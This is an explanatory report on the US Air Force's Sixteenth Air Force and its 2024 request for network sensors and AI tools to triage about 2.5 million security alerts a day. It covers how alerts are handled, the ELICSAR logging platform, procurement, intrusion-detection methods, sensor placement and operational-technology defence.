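# The US Air Force's search for AI tools and sensors to defend its networks

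## The Sixteenth Air Force and what it defends

In September 2024 Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, commander of the US Air Force's Sixteenth Air Force, said the organisation needed better sensors on its networks and artificial intelligence (AI) to help sort about 2.5 million security alerts a day. Hensley said in an interview published by Air Force Times (2024) that it could not hire enough people to sort them by hand. The Sixteenth Air Force, also known as Air Forces Cyber, has its headquarters in San Antonio, Texas, and handles cyber operations, intelligence, electronic warfare and information operations.

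The Air Force calls the combined use of these fields information warfare. Guttieri's *Accelerate Change or Lose the Information War* quotes a working definition from Air Force writings that gives it two purposes: to change how opponents and their systems behave, and to keep one's own side free to act. Defending networks serves the second purpose, and most of this history concerns that defence.

### The merger of 2019

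The Air Force formed the command on 11 October 2019 by merging the 24th Air Force, which ran cyber operations, with the 25th Air Force, which ran intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). ISR means collecting information about an opponent from aircraft, intercepted signals and other sources, and analyzing it. Both headquarters were numbered air forces, a tier above the wings and below a major command.

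The 24th and 25th Air Forces had worked together for years before they merged. When the Air Force announced the merger, Fifth Domain (2019) noted that the 24th had always supplied the cyber staff for Air Forces Cyber and the 25th the intelligence staff. The teams they formed for US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for American military cyber operations, therefore mixed people from two organisations. This made the teams hard to command and oversee, according to C4ISRNET's *With a new setup, the Air Force hopes to improve information warfare operations*. In July 2018 the Air Force partly addressed this by moving the 24th from Air Force Space Command to Air Combat Command, which put cyber and ISR under the same major command. Secretary of the Air Force Heather Wilson said the aim was to "drive faster decisions as we fight", as quoted in *24th AF changes command, commander during ceremony*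 (Biermann, 2018).

General Mike Holmes, who then led Air Combat Command, said that with cyber and intelligence together, he could plan what intelligence to collect before taking an action and so make better-informed decisions, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC discusses 16th Air Force as new information warfare NAF* (2019). Holmes added that the Air Force would train and equip people for the combatant commands rather than run information warfare campaigns of its own. The combatant commands are the 11 joint headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a particular function. Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh, the first commander of the Sixteenth Air Force, said the Air Force had been unable to integrate its operations because the fields were spread over several organisations, C4ISRNET (2019) reported.

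The Air Force had deliberately kept some areas, such as intelligence and electronic warfare, separate to comply with law and policy, Haugh said in a webcast covered by Defense News (2020), and the new command had to work with lawyers to settle who could do what. The command met Air Combat Command's requirements for full operation in July 2020, nine months after the ceremony.

Whitney McNamara, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, did not oppose grouping these fields but thought it could lead the Air Force to gloss over the weaknesses of each. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *16th Air Force Launches Information Ops for the Digital Age* (2019), McNamara warned that services that group them usually keep favouring cyber at the expense of electronic warfare and of command and intelligence systems. Five years later, Hensley named targeting,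 cybersecurity and the analysis of ISR data as the priorities, which only partly bears out the warning, since electronic warfare was missing but intelligence had kept its place.

### Missions, size and chain of command

Network defence is one of the command's several jobs. It flies reconnaissance aircraft and analyses what they collect, forecasts the weather for military operations, gathers signals intelligence in support of the National Security Agency, and carries out offensive and defensive cyber operations. *Air Force integrates missions, strengthens information warfare capabilities* (Bultman, 2019) put its size at nearly 32,000 people at the start. Hensley's official biography, *Lieutenant General Thomas K. Hensley* (16th Air Force), gave more than 49,000 in August 2024, and *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses as Frontier AI Reshapes the Joint Kill Chain* (Guzman, September 2026)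 gave about 45,000 at 123 locations. These totals may not count the same categories of staff, so they are weak evidence of growth or cuts.

The commander reports to more than one higher headquarters. Within the Air Force, the command is part of Air Combat Command, for which it organises, trains and equips forces. A 2024 plan would have raised the command's status. It is also the Air Force's component of US Cyber Command. In that role, the commander leads a second headquarters, the Joint Force Headquarters-Cyber (Air Force), which plans and carries out cyber operations in support of four combatant commands: Cyber Command itself, European Command, Space Command and Strategic Command. The command's fact sheet, *Sixteenth Air Force (Air Forces Cyber)*, describes both roles.

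The same fact sheet also lists the commander as the "Cybersecurity Service Provider" for the Department of the Air Force Information Network, which serves the Air Force and the Space Force. This title matters more for the 2024 request because it makes the command responsible for watching the network and responding to intrusions. The commander also decides whether cyberspace weapon systems may connect to the network.

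Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meet USAF’s Most Widely Spread Cyber Weapon System* reports that in late 2017 the main Air Force network, which carries everyday business such as email and file sharing, had between 600,000 and 700,000 endpoints, meaning keyboards and other devices through which someone can reach the network. That figure leaves out much of what the Sixteenth Air Force now has to protect, including classified networks, weapons, command systems and operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as power and water systems. Guzman (2026), in *16th Air Force Accelerates OT Cyber Defense to Secure Warfighting Systems*, describes OT as a growing part of the command's work.

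### Who watches the networks

The 688th Cyberspace Wing, also based in San Antonio, keeps the round-the-clock watch. It has over 3,200 airmen, civilians and contractors in 27 units, according to 16th Air Force's *688th Cyberspace Wing*. That is about one in fourteen of the command's people, and many of the 3,200 do other work, such as installing communications equipment or deploying with it.

At a security operations center (SOC), staff watch a network day and night and respond to alerts. The wing's 33rd Cyberspace Operations Squadron does this work for the Air Force, with help from a reserve squadron, the 426th. Its main tool is Air Force Cyberspace Defense, a set of devices and programs spread across the network. The Air Force classes it as a "weapon system", a designation the Chief of Staff gave to several cyber tools in March 2013. One of those tools is a system for running the network,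 and according to Air Combat Command's *Cyberspace Security and Control System* (2025), the official designation makes it easier to prioritise and fund.

Other squadrons run the network. From bases in Virginia, Colorado, Kansas, Hawaii and Germany, they manage the security software on individual computers, control the traffic entering and leaving each base's network, and fix faults. They also look for anomalies, but act on them at the direction of a higher headquarters. The people who notice an intrusion may therefore work in a different squadron and time zone from those who can change the affected machine.

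A cyber protection team is a military team that hunts for intruders and responds to incidents on chosen networks. While the SOC monitors everything broadly, a team examines one network in depth with specialised tools, removes any intruder it finds and then hardens the network against a return. One Air Force tool kit for these hunts works either remotely or on site, according to Air Combat Command's *Cyberspace Vulnerability Assessment/Hunter* (2022).

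These teams belong to the 67th Cyberspace Wing, which carries out the command's cyber operations, not to the 688th. Hensley came to see the split as a weakness. At a conference in September 2025, Hensley said the Air Force had always treated monitoring and hunting as separate missions, although both exist to secure the same networks. AFCEA's *Air Force Looks To Better Synchronize Defensive Cyber Operations* reports that the command was drawing up a plan to bring the two closer. Breaking Defense's *With AI hackers in mind, Air Forces Cyber develops defensive ‘campaign plan’* reports that by August 2026 Hensley was describing the SOCs, the network operations centers and the cyber protection teams as parts of a single effort.

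### One event, from sensor to response

Suppose an airman opens the attachment of a forged email, and a malicious program installs itself on an office computer. The program then tries to contact a server outside the Air Force for instructions.

To get out, the program's message has to pass through a gateway. In late 2017 all traffic on the main network went through 16 gateways, each probably made up of hundreds of devices and programs. Along the way, the message passes network sensors, which are hardware or software that records activity on a network or computer and reports signs of intrusion. Sensors can recognise these signs by comparing traffic with signatures, which are technical descriptions of known threats. The 33rd's staff were adding new signatures every day. If the message matches one, the system raises an alert, an automatic warning that recorded activity may be an intrusion.

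The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts to dismiss, which to group together and which to pass to a person. Air Force Cyberspace Defense uses software for part of this. It sorts suspicious activity into nine categories and, depending on the category, either handles the activity automatically or notifies a member of the squadron. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Infographic* (2018), Category 1 is the most serious and means that an outsider has gained an administrator's control of a machine. Category 9 is harmless. Category 8 is for suspicious activity that nobody has yet explained, and staff must investigate each case until they can move it to another category, because they may not close it in Category 8.

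The alert in this example goes to an analyst as a Category 8. The analyst searches older traffic records to see whether this computer or any others have contacted the same server before. Intelligence reports may show which servers or methods a foreign group has been using, and this is one place where having cyber and ISR staff under one commander should help. If the analyst finds the program, the case is reclassified as malicious software. If someone has already used the program to get into the computer, the case moves up to Category 2, or to Category 1 if the intruder has administrator privileges.

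According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Cyberspace Defense* (2025), the crew first establishes how far the intrusion extends, then develops courses of action, and then chooses and carries out the response, dealing with law enforcement where malicious software is involved. In this case the first step would probably be to cut the computer off from the network. Someone at the base may then have to repair it by hand. JBSA News' *Sixteenth Air Force’s 688th Cyberspace Wing boosts network security to block fast-moving threats* (2026) describes how the 688th wing already divides the work this way for a more routine problem. In July 2026 the wing began quarantining computers that failed a security check and passing them to local communications squadrons to fix. If the intruder has spread to other machines, the response may require a cyber protection team.

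Forensic specialists meanwhile take the program apart to learn what it did and what damage it caused. A technical description of it can then become a new signature, so the next copy sets off an alert sooner.

Many alerts are false positives, set off by harmless activity. The message to the outside server, for example, might have come from a legitimate program checking for updates. An analyst who finds a false positive closes the case as Category 9, and staff then usually adjust the system to recognise the same activity next time. In 2017 the 33rd's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Samuel Snoddy, named the Category 9 cases that came from "our own people" as one of the squadron's major challenges. He also found it hard to give the squadron a success rate, because no one can count intrusions that go unnoticed.

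At that time the squadron had 306 people and had opened about 1,500 investigations in twelve months. The command's 2.5 million alerts a day come to roughly 900 million a year. The investigation count is seven years older and covers one squadron rather than the whole command, so the ratio between the two means little. But even if investigations had since grown a hundredfold, only about one alert in 6,000 would have led to one. Nearly all the sorting has to happen before an investigation opens, and Air Force Times reported that much of it still needed a person in 2024.

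## What the command asked for in September 2024

### The Phoenix Initiative

The command began looking for outside help about a year before Hensley gave the figure of 2.5 million alerts. On 1 and 2 August 2023 it met people from industry, universities and government at the Project Phoenix Summit at Joint Base San Antonio-Lackland. According to McGovern's *First-ever Project Phoenix Summit 2023 aims to enhance Information Warfare* (2023), a working group of 17 airmen and 10 civilians had to identify the main problems and dependencies in information warfare and suggest ways to reduce vulnerabilities. A dependency is something a mission cannot do without, such as a particular network.

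Hensley, then the deputy commander and new to the organisation, told the group that integrating the command's many fields was still a challenge. The group planned to meet online every month and in person every quarter. McGovern's account of the summit mentions neither alerts nor AI, so the needs of 2024 probably developed afterwards. Albon reported in *Air Force's information warfare hub seeks high-tech sensors, AI tools* (2024) that the command spent months working out which of its missions mattered most and where they were most vulnerable.

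Brian Cook, the command's technical director, led the summit. He said the command had worked with outsiders before, but less deliberately than it wanted to. The Phoenix Initiative was its attempt to formalize those relationships. Within the initiative, Project Phoenix brings together mid-ranking specialists for sprints of several months, according to SIGNAL Media's *16th Air Force Advances Phoenix Initiative*.

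Cook gave a further reason in DefenseScoop's *16th Air Force looking to reevaluate how it generates requirements*. The US military leads in offensive cyber operations and electromagnetic attack, Cook said, but industry and universities mostly lead in the command's other fields. Network defence is one of those other fields, so the command had good reason to ask companies what they could already do before writing its own specification.

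Cook told SIGNAL Media that the command's interests included AI and machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, and that it was working with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the intelligence agencies to see what they had. Cook's example of useful automation was office work. Staff turned masses of data into spreadsheets and then into slides, and an up-to-date dashboard could replace both. The command also had an agreement with the University of Texas system, whose El Paso and San Antonio campuses took part. Its work with universities included analysing malicious software and looking for weaknesses in operational technology.

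### Three priority missions

By September 2024 the review had produced three priorities:

- targeting, which means choosing what to attack and working out how;
- cybersecurity;
- the Distributed Common Ground System (DCGS), the Air Force's network of sites and software for analysing ISR data.

The command was then examining where in these missions it could accept some risk and where it needed new sensors, AI tools or other equipment. The alerts belong to the second priority, but the other two also rely on secure networks. Cook similarly said that the command's organisations would still depend on the same infrastructure even if a reorganisation separated them. An intruder on a shared network could therefore disrupt intelligence analysis or targeting as well as office computers.

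### The interviews of 17 September

Hensley took command in August 2024. On 17 September, Hensley spoke separately to Defense News and Breaking Defense at the Air, Space and Cyber Conference in National Harbor, Maryland. Their articles overlap and together contain the entire public request.

Hensley started with the volume of alerts. Albon, in Defense News, reported 2.5 million a day as the command's total. Breaking Defense's *Air Force cyber official says AI could help DAF* (2024) reported "nearly" 2.5 million for the whole Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. The two versions are compatible because the command watches the networks of both services. Hensley expected the number to grow as the department connected more weapon systems and battle management systems, the software commanders use to direct forces in combat.

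More staff would not solve the problem. "We're not going to mass our way out of this," Hensley said. Even if each alert took an analyst only one minute, 2.5 million alerts a day would need about 5,200 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year, well over the 3,200 in the entire 688th Cyberspace Wing. So either software was already handling most alerts, or many went unexamined. Hensley said the command had high-performance computers and databases to process them.

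Hensley's first request was for better sensing. The headline's "high-tech sensors" are network sensors, not cameras or radars. Hensley wanted to understand the networks better, find their "key nodes" (points where connections meet, such as gateways or important servers), and put "precision sensors" there for continuous monitoring. The command already operated precision sensors but needed more because aircraft and weapons were coming to depend on a growing range of classified and unclassified networks. Hensley also wanted several layers of monitoring, since an intruder who got past one might still set off another.

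Neither account defines "precision sensor". Hensley mentioned them right after saying that the command could not hire people to work sensors, which suggests that the aim was to watch a few important places closely instead of covering everything evenly. But every new sensor also produces alerts, so unless the new ones were unusually selective or replaced noisier equipment, they would add to the load that the second half of the request was supposed to reduce.

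That second half was AI. Hensley wanted software to do "content triage" and data analysis, and to pass on to staff only the work that needs human judgement. In the Breaking Defense interview, Hensley also mentioned analysis of metadata, which is information about a message or file, such as its sender, destination, time and size, rather than its contents. The software would help remove false alarms so that people could concentrate on real threats. Hensley said AI would help staff do their jobs better, not take those jobs over. That was plausible, at least for the existing staff, because hiring was ruled out and the number of alerts was rising.

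Breaking Defense suggested that the idea "may not be too far fetched" because the department had already released NIPRGPT, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, to its staff. That release is weak evidence, because NIPRGPT helped people with communications and routine tasks, one request at a time. Sorting 2.5 million alerts a day means reliably handling about 29 every second, most of them produced by machines.

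Neither account mentions attackers who use AI. In September 2024 Hensley described a problem with the number of alerts and a shortage of people. The plan that Breaking Defense covered in August 2026 was a response to attacks run by AI.

### What the Air Force already had

The command already had a platform for collecting the data, which Hensley identified as the Enterprise Logging Ingest and Cyber Situational Awareness Refinery, or ELICSAR. Computers and network devices keep logs, which are records of events such as logins, connections and changes to files. ELICSAR gathers such data in one place, where analysts can search it and run programs on it. An analyst can then trace an infection without requesting records from each base.

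The Air Force awarded Enlighten IT Consulting, a Maryland company, a contract for the platform on 30 March 2021, according to Defense Daily (2021). The contract was worth about $66.3 million and covered work until the end of March 2024. The announcement, reproduced in AFCEA's *Enlighten IT is Providing Cyber Situational Awareness for Big Data Platforms*, describes a government-owned, cloud-based platform that operates at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels.

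A second contract with the same company began the next day, 1 April 2024, and was in force when Hensley spoke. HigherGov's *FA830724CB007*, a page in a database of government contracts, lists its maximum value as about $97.4 million over 28 months. That is up to $42 million a year, compared with about $22 million under the first contract. The competition was open to all companies but drew only one bid. By the time of the interviews, the Air Force had been paying for this platform for more than three years.

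Hensley said the platform lacked "the AI/ML logic that can help us do things faster", which the Air Force had not yet "bolted" on. This seems at odds with the 2021 announcement, which mentioned complex analytics for identifying advanced threats, probably because analytics includes much besides machine learning. For example, a person can write a rule that lists every computer that has contacted a known hostile server, and the platform can run it across a huge number of records. Such a rule finds only what its author thought to look for. A model trained on past alerts might rank new ones by how closely they resemble earlier intrusions, without anyone writing a rule for each case.

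If Hensley's description was accurate, the command could build an alert-sorting system on data it already held. But the three classification levels would complicate this, because a tool that worked on the unclassified platform would presumably need separate approval, and perhaps separate training, before it could run on secret or top secret data.

### Interviews without a solicitation

Hensley told reporters what the command needed. Neither account mentions a solicitation (a formal invitation to bid) or gives a technical specification, price or delivery date. Hensley said the command was "engaging with industry" and other partners to see how they could create the tools. The command had not yet requested money, and any request would probably go through a list of unfunded needs sent to Congress.

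Even a request for information, an early formal step in which an agency surveys the market before deciding whether and how to buy, looks quite different. In November 2025 the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which handles the ELICSAR contracts, published one on further work on the platform. The copy in SAM Daily's *Request for Information* (2025) has a reference number, a contracting office, two named contacts and a deadline for replies.

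Fourteen months after the interviews, the Air Force was still asking companies in the notice how they would "deploy, develop, and sustain" the platform's data storage and analytics, and connect them to smaller systems that analyse data closer to where it originates. The title includes the words "Automated Remediation", meaning that software would fix weaknesses by itself, but the description below it mentions neither AI nor the triage of alerts. The notice is therefore evidence that development of the platform continued, but not that the Air Force had added what Hensley found missing.

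The interviews could still have had practical effects, because Phoenix gave companies a way to respond to loosely stated problems. Cook told DefenseScoop that the command was asking its own units for their "tough problems" and research interests so that it could share them with outsiders. Companies wanted to know what the command was struggling with before deciding where to spend their own research money. They had little use for general briefings about the mission, which they could get anywhere.

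Most of the resulting efforts had led to contracts through commercial solutions openings, in which an agency describes an area of interest and companies propose products or ideas. This process is faster than the usual route, and the Air Force had used it for the first ELICSAR contract. Phoenix's first effort of this type was for training ISR airmen who support special operations forces, but the method did not yet have a public record in alert triage. Small businesses could also seek certain research funds by pitching an idea before the military had registered a formal requirement, an official statement of a capability it needs. The command would then look for a unit willing to sponsor the idea. Cook said many small businesses had assumed they could not apply for these funds until a requirement was registered.

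For a company in that position, a commander's interview was a useful hint about which pitches might find a sponsor, but more detailed information was probably available. Cook was planning classified briefings on the command's hard problems for a conference in November 2024, where companies with security clearances may have learned what the public accounts leave out.

### What counts as an alert

Hensley was fairly specific about where the sensors should go, which tasks AI should take over, which existing platform lacked AI, and what people should do with the time they saved. The most quoted part of the request, the figure of 2.5 million alerts, is much harder to interpret because neither account defines an alert.

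Military doctrine only partly clarifies what counts as an alert. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012), a manual for the whole Department of Defense, defines an event as "any observable occurrence in a system and/or network". An incident is an action taken through computer networks that harms or could harm an information system or the information in it. The glossary has no entry for "alert", but elsewhere the manual uses the word for messages from automated systems, for example when a network sensor detects suspicious traffic or antivirus software finds an infected device. Someone must then do a preliminary analysis, and an event that does not meet the criteria for an incident may go no further. By this usage, the 2.5 million alerts are messages to check rather than confirmed attacks, and the number of real intrusions among them could be tiny.

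The total also depends on how the software counts. If the malicious program from the forged email tried to reach its outside server every ten minutes, a sensor at the gateway might raise 144 alerts in a day, and antivirus software on the computer might add one more. Software that groups related alerts could then combine all 145 into a single case. Hensley did not say whether the 2.5 million was counted before or after such grouping, or whether it included attempts that security software had already blocked.

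Older Air Force figures differ widely depending on what is counted. Bellamy (2016), in *How the U.S. Air Force Monitors 1 Million Cyber Attacks Per Day*, reported an Air Force estimate of more than 1 million "cyber attacks" a day on a network of more than 1 million computer systems, some of them airborne. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cyberspace Weapon System Fully Operational*, a colonel said one squadron made more than 1 billion firewall, web and email blocks a week. That is over 140 million a day, or nearly 60 times Hensley's figure. These numbers can't establish whether attacks rose or fell between 2016 and 2024, because attacks, blocks and alerts are different things, and the Air Force seems to have published no series that counts any one of them in the same way over time.

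Hensley also did not say how to judge whether the new tools worked. The stated aim was to "move faster and more efficiently", with no baseline or target. Hensley wanted to remove false alarms but did not estimate how many there were. It was unclear whether the software would be allowed to close alerts on its own or only rank them for a person to check.

These omissions matter because a tool can easily cut the number of alerts sharply, but it is hard to evaluate whether it dismissed the right ones. A tool that dismissed 99 per cent of them would still leave 25,000 a day, enough work for about 50 analysts at one minute per alert. That would be a great improvement if all the real intrusions were among the 25,000, but if the tool had dismissed a handful of them along with the other alerts, the command might not find out for months.

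## How network sensors detect an intrusion and where they are placed

Whether a network sensor detects an intruder depends on which activity it records, how it tests that activity and where it is placed. Some sensors copy the traffic passing a junction in the network, while others are programs that run on individual computers. An organisation can also gather the logs from its computers and network devices into one place and search them. The malicious program from the forged email would leave different traces in the traffic, on the computer and in the logs.

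### Traffic, computers and logs

Data crosses a network in packets. Each packet has a header, which includes the addresses of the sender and the recipient, and usually a payload, which is the content. Computers normally ignore packets addressed to other machines, but a traffic sensor accepts every packet that reaches it.

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) describes two common ways to give a sensor a copy of network traffic. Many switches, the devices that connect machines on a local network, have a spanning port that copies all traffic passing through the switch. This port is inexpensive to use, but it may miss some traffic if the switch is overloaded or badly configured. A network tap connects the sensor directly to the cable and copies everything on it. Taps cost extra, and installing one generally interrupts the network temporarily.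 Both methods are still in use, although the guide is old and NIST, the US standards agency that published it, abandoned a revision drafted in 2012.

A sensor that works from a copy of the traffic cannot reliably stop an attack, because the original packets still travel to their destination. To block attacks, an organisation has to put the sensor inline, so that all the traffic passes through it. But a fault or false positive can then hold up legitimate traffic, which on a military network might include orders.

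In the email example, a sensor at the gateway could record the program's message to its outside server. It would miss whatever the program did on the computer itself, and any attempt to reach a neighbouring machine if that traffic never crossed the gateway.

Encryption scrambles the payload so that only the two ends of the connection can read it, and Cisco's *Server Farm Security in the Business Ready Data Center Architecture v2.1* lists it among the techniques for evading intrusion detection. The sensor can still record addresses, times and sizes, so it might show that an office computer contacts the same unfamiliar server every ten minutes, but not what the two exchange. Some organisations decrypt traffic at the gateway, inspect it and encrypt it again. This takes a lot of computing power and creates a single point where an intruder could read all the decrypted traffic.

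Software on the computer itself largely avoids this problem because it can examine data before encryption or after decryption. It can also record which programs are running, which files they change and which settings someone has changed. In the example, it could record that an email attachment had started a new program. But it covers only the machine it runs on, and an intruder with administrator privileges may be able to turn it off.

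The Air Force uses ELICSAR to collect logs centrally, which lets an analyst connect events on different machines. Suppose the email arrives at 9:00, an unfamiliar program starts at 9:05, and at 9:20 someone uses the same employee's password to log in to a file server the employee has never used. Each event might look harmless on its own. Similarly, Scarfone and Mell warn that if two traffic sensors each record a different step of an attack, neither may raise an alert.

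Logs contain only what devices record, and an intruder may turn the recording off. Doing so can reveal the intruder, because it can create a log entry of its own. One of Scarfone and Mell's sample signatures is a log entry showing that a computer's auditing has been disabled. The entry helps only if a copy leaves the computer before the intruder can delete it.

### Known signatures and departures from normal

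The simplest way to detect an intrusion is to compare activity with a list of signatures. This is very effective against known threats but weak against new ones. Scarfone and Mell describe a signature for an attachment called "freepics.exe", which would fail if the attacker renamed the file "freepics2.exe". This helps explain why the 33rd's staff were adding signatures every day. Signatures are also poor at detecting attacks made up of several steps, none of them clearly hostile.

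An anomaly detection sensor first builds a profile of normal activity over a training period, usually of days or weeks. It might find, for example, that web browsing takes up 13 per cent of the internet connection's capacity during working hours, and then raise an alert when the share goes well above that. This can expose an attack that nobody has seen before, as long as the attack looks unusual.

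The profile can be wrong in several ways. If an intruder is already active during training, the profile will include that activity as normal. If the profile keeps adjusting to new behaviour, an attacker can start with very little activity and increase it slowly enough to stay within the limits. Harmless but rare events cause false alarms. For example, a monthly maintenance job that moves large files will raise an alert if it did not run during training.

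Analysts also often struggle to work out why an anomaly alert went off. Unlike a signature match, which identifies the threat it resembles, an anomaly alert may show only that some measurement was unusually high, which leaves the 33rd with another Category 8 case.

Some sensors also check whether traffic follows the rules of its protocol, the agreed format in which two programs communicate. If usernames can have at most 20 characters, a sensor can flag one with 1,000 as suspicious without needing a signature or a local profile. But this check misses attacks that follow the rules, so a malicious program could evade it by making its message look like an ordinary web request. Most products combine several detection methods.

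The 688th wing has also begun to restrict which programs can run. According to 16th Air Force (2026), it planned to introduce software in August 2026 that removes unapproved programs and stops them from operating. Staff list the programs that are allowed, rather than the dangerous ones as with signatures, so the program from the email would fail the check even if it were completely new. Local communications squadrons had to compile a list for each unit so that the system would not block software the unit needed for its missions.

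### Choosing the "key nodes"

Hensley's idea of putting sensors at "key nodes" is a version of what mathematicians call the maximum coverage problem. Given a fixed number of sensors, the task is to choose the sites that together cover the most. The following example is an illustration, not a description of a real Air Force network. Six mission paths, the routes that data takes for six different missions, cross three possible sensor sites:

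- Site A covers paths 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Site B covers paths 1, 2 and 5.
- Site C covers paths 3, 4 and 6.

Suppose there is money for two sensors. An obvious method is to start with the site that covers the most paths, then add the one that covers the most new paths. That means starting with site A, which covers four. Site B would then add only path 5, and site C only path 6, so the total is five either way. But B and C together cover all six paths, including the four that A covers, so the best pair leaves out A, even though it is the busiest junction.

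Computer scientists call this step-by-step method greedy. It is attractive because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly to check them all. There are about 10^37 ways to choose 20 sites out of 600, while the greedy method evaluates one site at a time, at most 12,000 times.

The greedy method also has a known guarantee. It always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The proof is short:

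1. Suppose the best choice of k sites covers N paths, and the greedy method has so far covered fewer. Call the difference the shortfall.
2. The k best sites together would add at least enough new paths to close the shortfall, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it or more.
3. The greedy method picks the site that adds the most, so its next step does at least as well. At most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the shortfall remains.
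4. After k steps the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of N, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

For two sensors, the formula guarantees 75 per cent, and the greedy choice in the example, A and B, covered five of the six paths, or 83 per cent. A planner could then improve that choice by trying swaps. Replacing A with C gives full coverage.

The guarantee still holds if some missions matter more than others. But it applies only to coverage, and a sensor on the right path may still fail to recognise an attack. The calculation also needs an accurate map of which missions use which connections, and Hensley spoke of understanding the networks better before placing sensors on them. Guzman reports in *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses* that the August 2026 defensive campaign plan likewise gave priority to key networks.

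Hensley wants several layers of monitoring, but sites B and C cover each path only once, so an intruder who evades one sensor meets no other. Adding a sensor at A would give paths 1 to 4 a second layer but leave paths 5 and 6 with one. If the missions on paths 5 and 6 were the most important, the third sensor would be better placed at a site that covers those paths again, even if it covered fewer paths in total.

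### The Air Force's own equipment

Years before Hensley's request, the Air Force had made sensors easier to place by replacing more than 100 regionally managed network entry points with 16 central ones, a change Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016. This left far fewer places where outside traffic could enter unobserved.

Air Force Intranet Control is the system that controls these entry points. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Intranet Control* (2025) lists 15 gateways for the secret network, three for the unclassified network in the Pacific, and more than 600 devices at the boundaries of bases. The system controls traffic between bases and to and from the outside. Two computers on the same base can probably exchange data without going through a gateway, so an intruder spreading within a base might go unnoticed at the gateways.

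Other equipment covers part of that gap. A U.S. Air Force budget document for fiscal year 2020 lists the Host Based Security System, which runs on individual computers. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the value of Air Force Cyberspace Defense, the 33rd's main tool, at $543 million. A separate system, Cyberspace Defense Analysis, protects important data and takes account of user behavior on the network, according to Air Combat Command's *Fact Sheet Alphabetical List*.

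These fact sheets describe what the systems are for but not how many sensors they use, where those sensors are or how often they miss an intrusion, so they don't show how much of the network the Air Force could monitor when Hensley asked for more sensors.

Cyber protection teams bring their own equipment. The Air Force's older hunting system, Cyberspace Vulnerability Assessment/Hunter, became fully operational on 12 February 2016 and includes the Mobile Interceptor Platform, according to Nextgov's *Air Force Space Command claims cyber testing milestone* (2016). Teams use the system inside the boundary of the network they are defending, according to Air Force Space Command's *Second cyberspace weapon system reaches Full Operational Capability status* (2016). It can therefore detect activity that a gateway sensor would miss.

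Each military service used to equip its teams slightly differently, which made training and maintenance less efficient. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had picked three companies to build prototypes of a common kit for Cyber Command's teams. This kit, called the Joint Cyber Hunt Kit, is in effect a portable security operations center (SOC).

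One of the three, Sealing Technologies, had the first four kits ready for delivery in March 2026. Each is the size of a suitcase and fits in an aircraft's overhead compartment. Breaking Defense's *First set of defensive cyber kits to be delivered to CYBERCOM units* reports that the four were part of an initial order of 12, and that a full production contract was worth up to $500 million over three years. Mike Kushin, an executive at the parent company, Parsons, expected to deliver 74 kits in 2026.

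Kushin explained that a remote SOC cannot monitor some military networks because they have no outside connection. A team has to travel to them and plug in. According to its manufacturer, the new kit has much more storage than older ones and uses AI to help identify and analyse threats. Hensley wanted this kind of help with the command's alerts, but Breaking Defense reported no test results for the kit.

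### Aircraft and other weapon systems

Aircraft and weapons also contain computers, many of which are older than the threats they now face. In December 2016 the Air Force opened the Cyber Resiliency Office for Weapons Systems in response to a demand from Congress. Pomerleau (2017) describes its task as ensuring that weapon systems can carry out their missions under attack. This aim is broader than detection, since an aircraft that keeps flying safely with an intruder in its computers is better protected than one that only alerts its crew.

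Five years later, Haugh, the command's first commander, still described the age of these systems as a problem. Pomerleau (2021), in *Air Force cyber defense taking aim at core weapon systems*, reports Haugh's view that many of them pre-date the modern cyber threats from Russia and China. The command therefore had to reduce the risk to equipment it could not quickly replace. Haugh wanted intelligence on who was targeting each system, and he wanted cyber protection teams to work more closely with the defenders at each base.

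Those local defenders included mission defense teams, each assigned to one weapon system, such as the F-22 or F-35 fighter or the DCGS. General Raduege told AFCEA that the teams would give each system a permanent cybersecurity presence. The Air Force was moving away from trying to defend the whole network equally because the task was "just too big". Hensley's plan to put sensors at key nodes follows the same reasoning.

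Bernstein (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology*, that defence leaders were still trying to secure old hardware as part of a wider Pentagon effort.

### Water, power and other control systems

Operational technology is often harder to monitor than an office network. Much of it depends on programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps, open valves or switch electrical equipment. The Air Force set up the Cyber Resiliency Office for Control Systems (CROCS) in 2024 to coordinate their protection.

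Host (2026) reports in *Inside the USAF’s Massive Budget Request for OT Cyber* that Daryl Haegley, the office's technical director, said many such systems can't be "pinged". Pinging a device means sending it a short query and waiting for a reply, which is an easy way to find out which machines are on an office network. Some old controllers can't answer, and an unexpected query may disrupt others. The Air Force therefore has to install passive sensors, which only listen. It must also get the results to cybersecurity specialists, because much of the information now stays with equipment operators, who generally lack cybersecurity skills.

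The other sources of evidence are weaker too. An old controller may have no room for security software and keep few logs. A passive sensor can copy its traffic, but controllers often use a manufacturer's own protocol. Scarfone and Mell note that full details of such protocols are often unavailable, which makes accurate analysis difficult. Anomaly detection may work better because a pump controller tends to repeat the same few exchanges all day, so its normal behaviour should be easier to describe than an office worker's.

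Attacks on American water utilities in summer 2026 showed why sensor placement matters. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) observed hostile activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July. The most common target was a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Traffic over such a modem can bypass the utility's main network, in which case a sensor at the main gateway would not record it.

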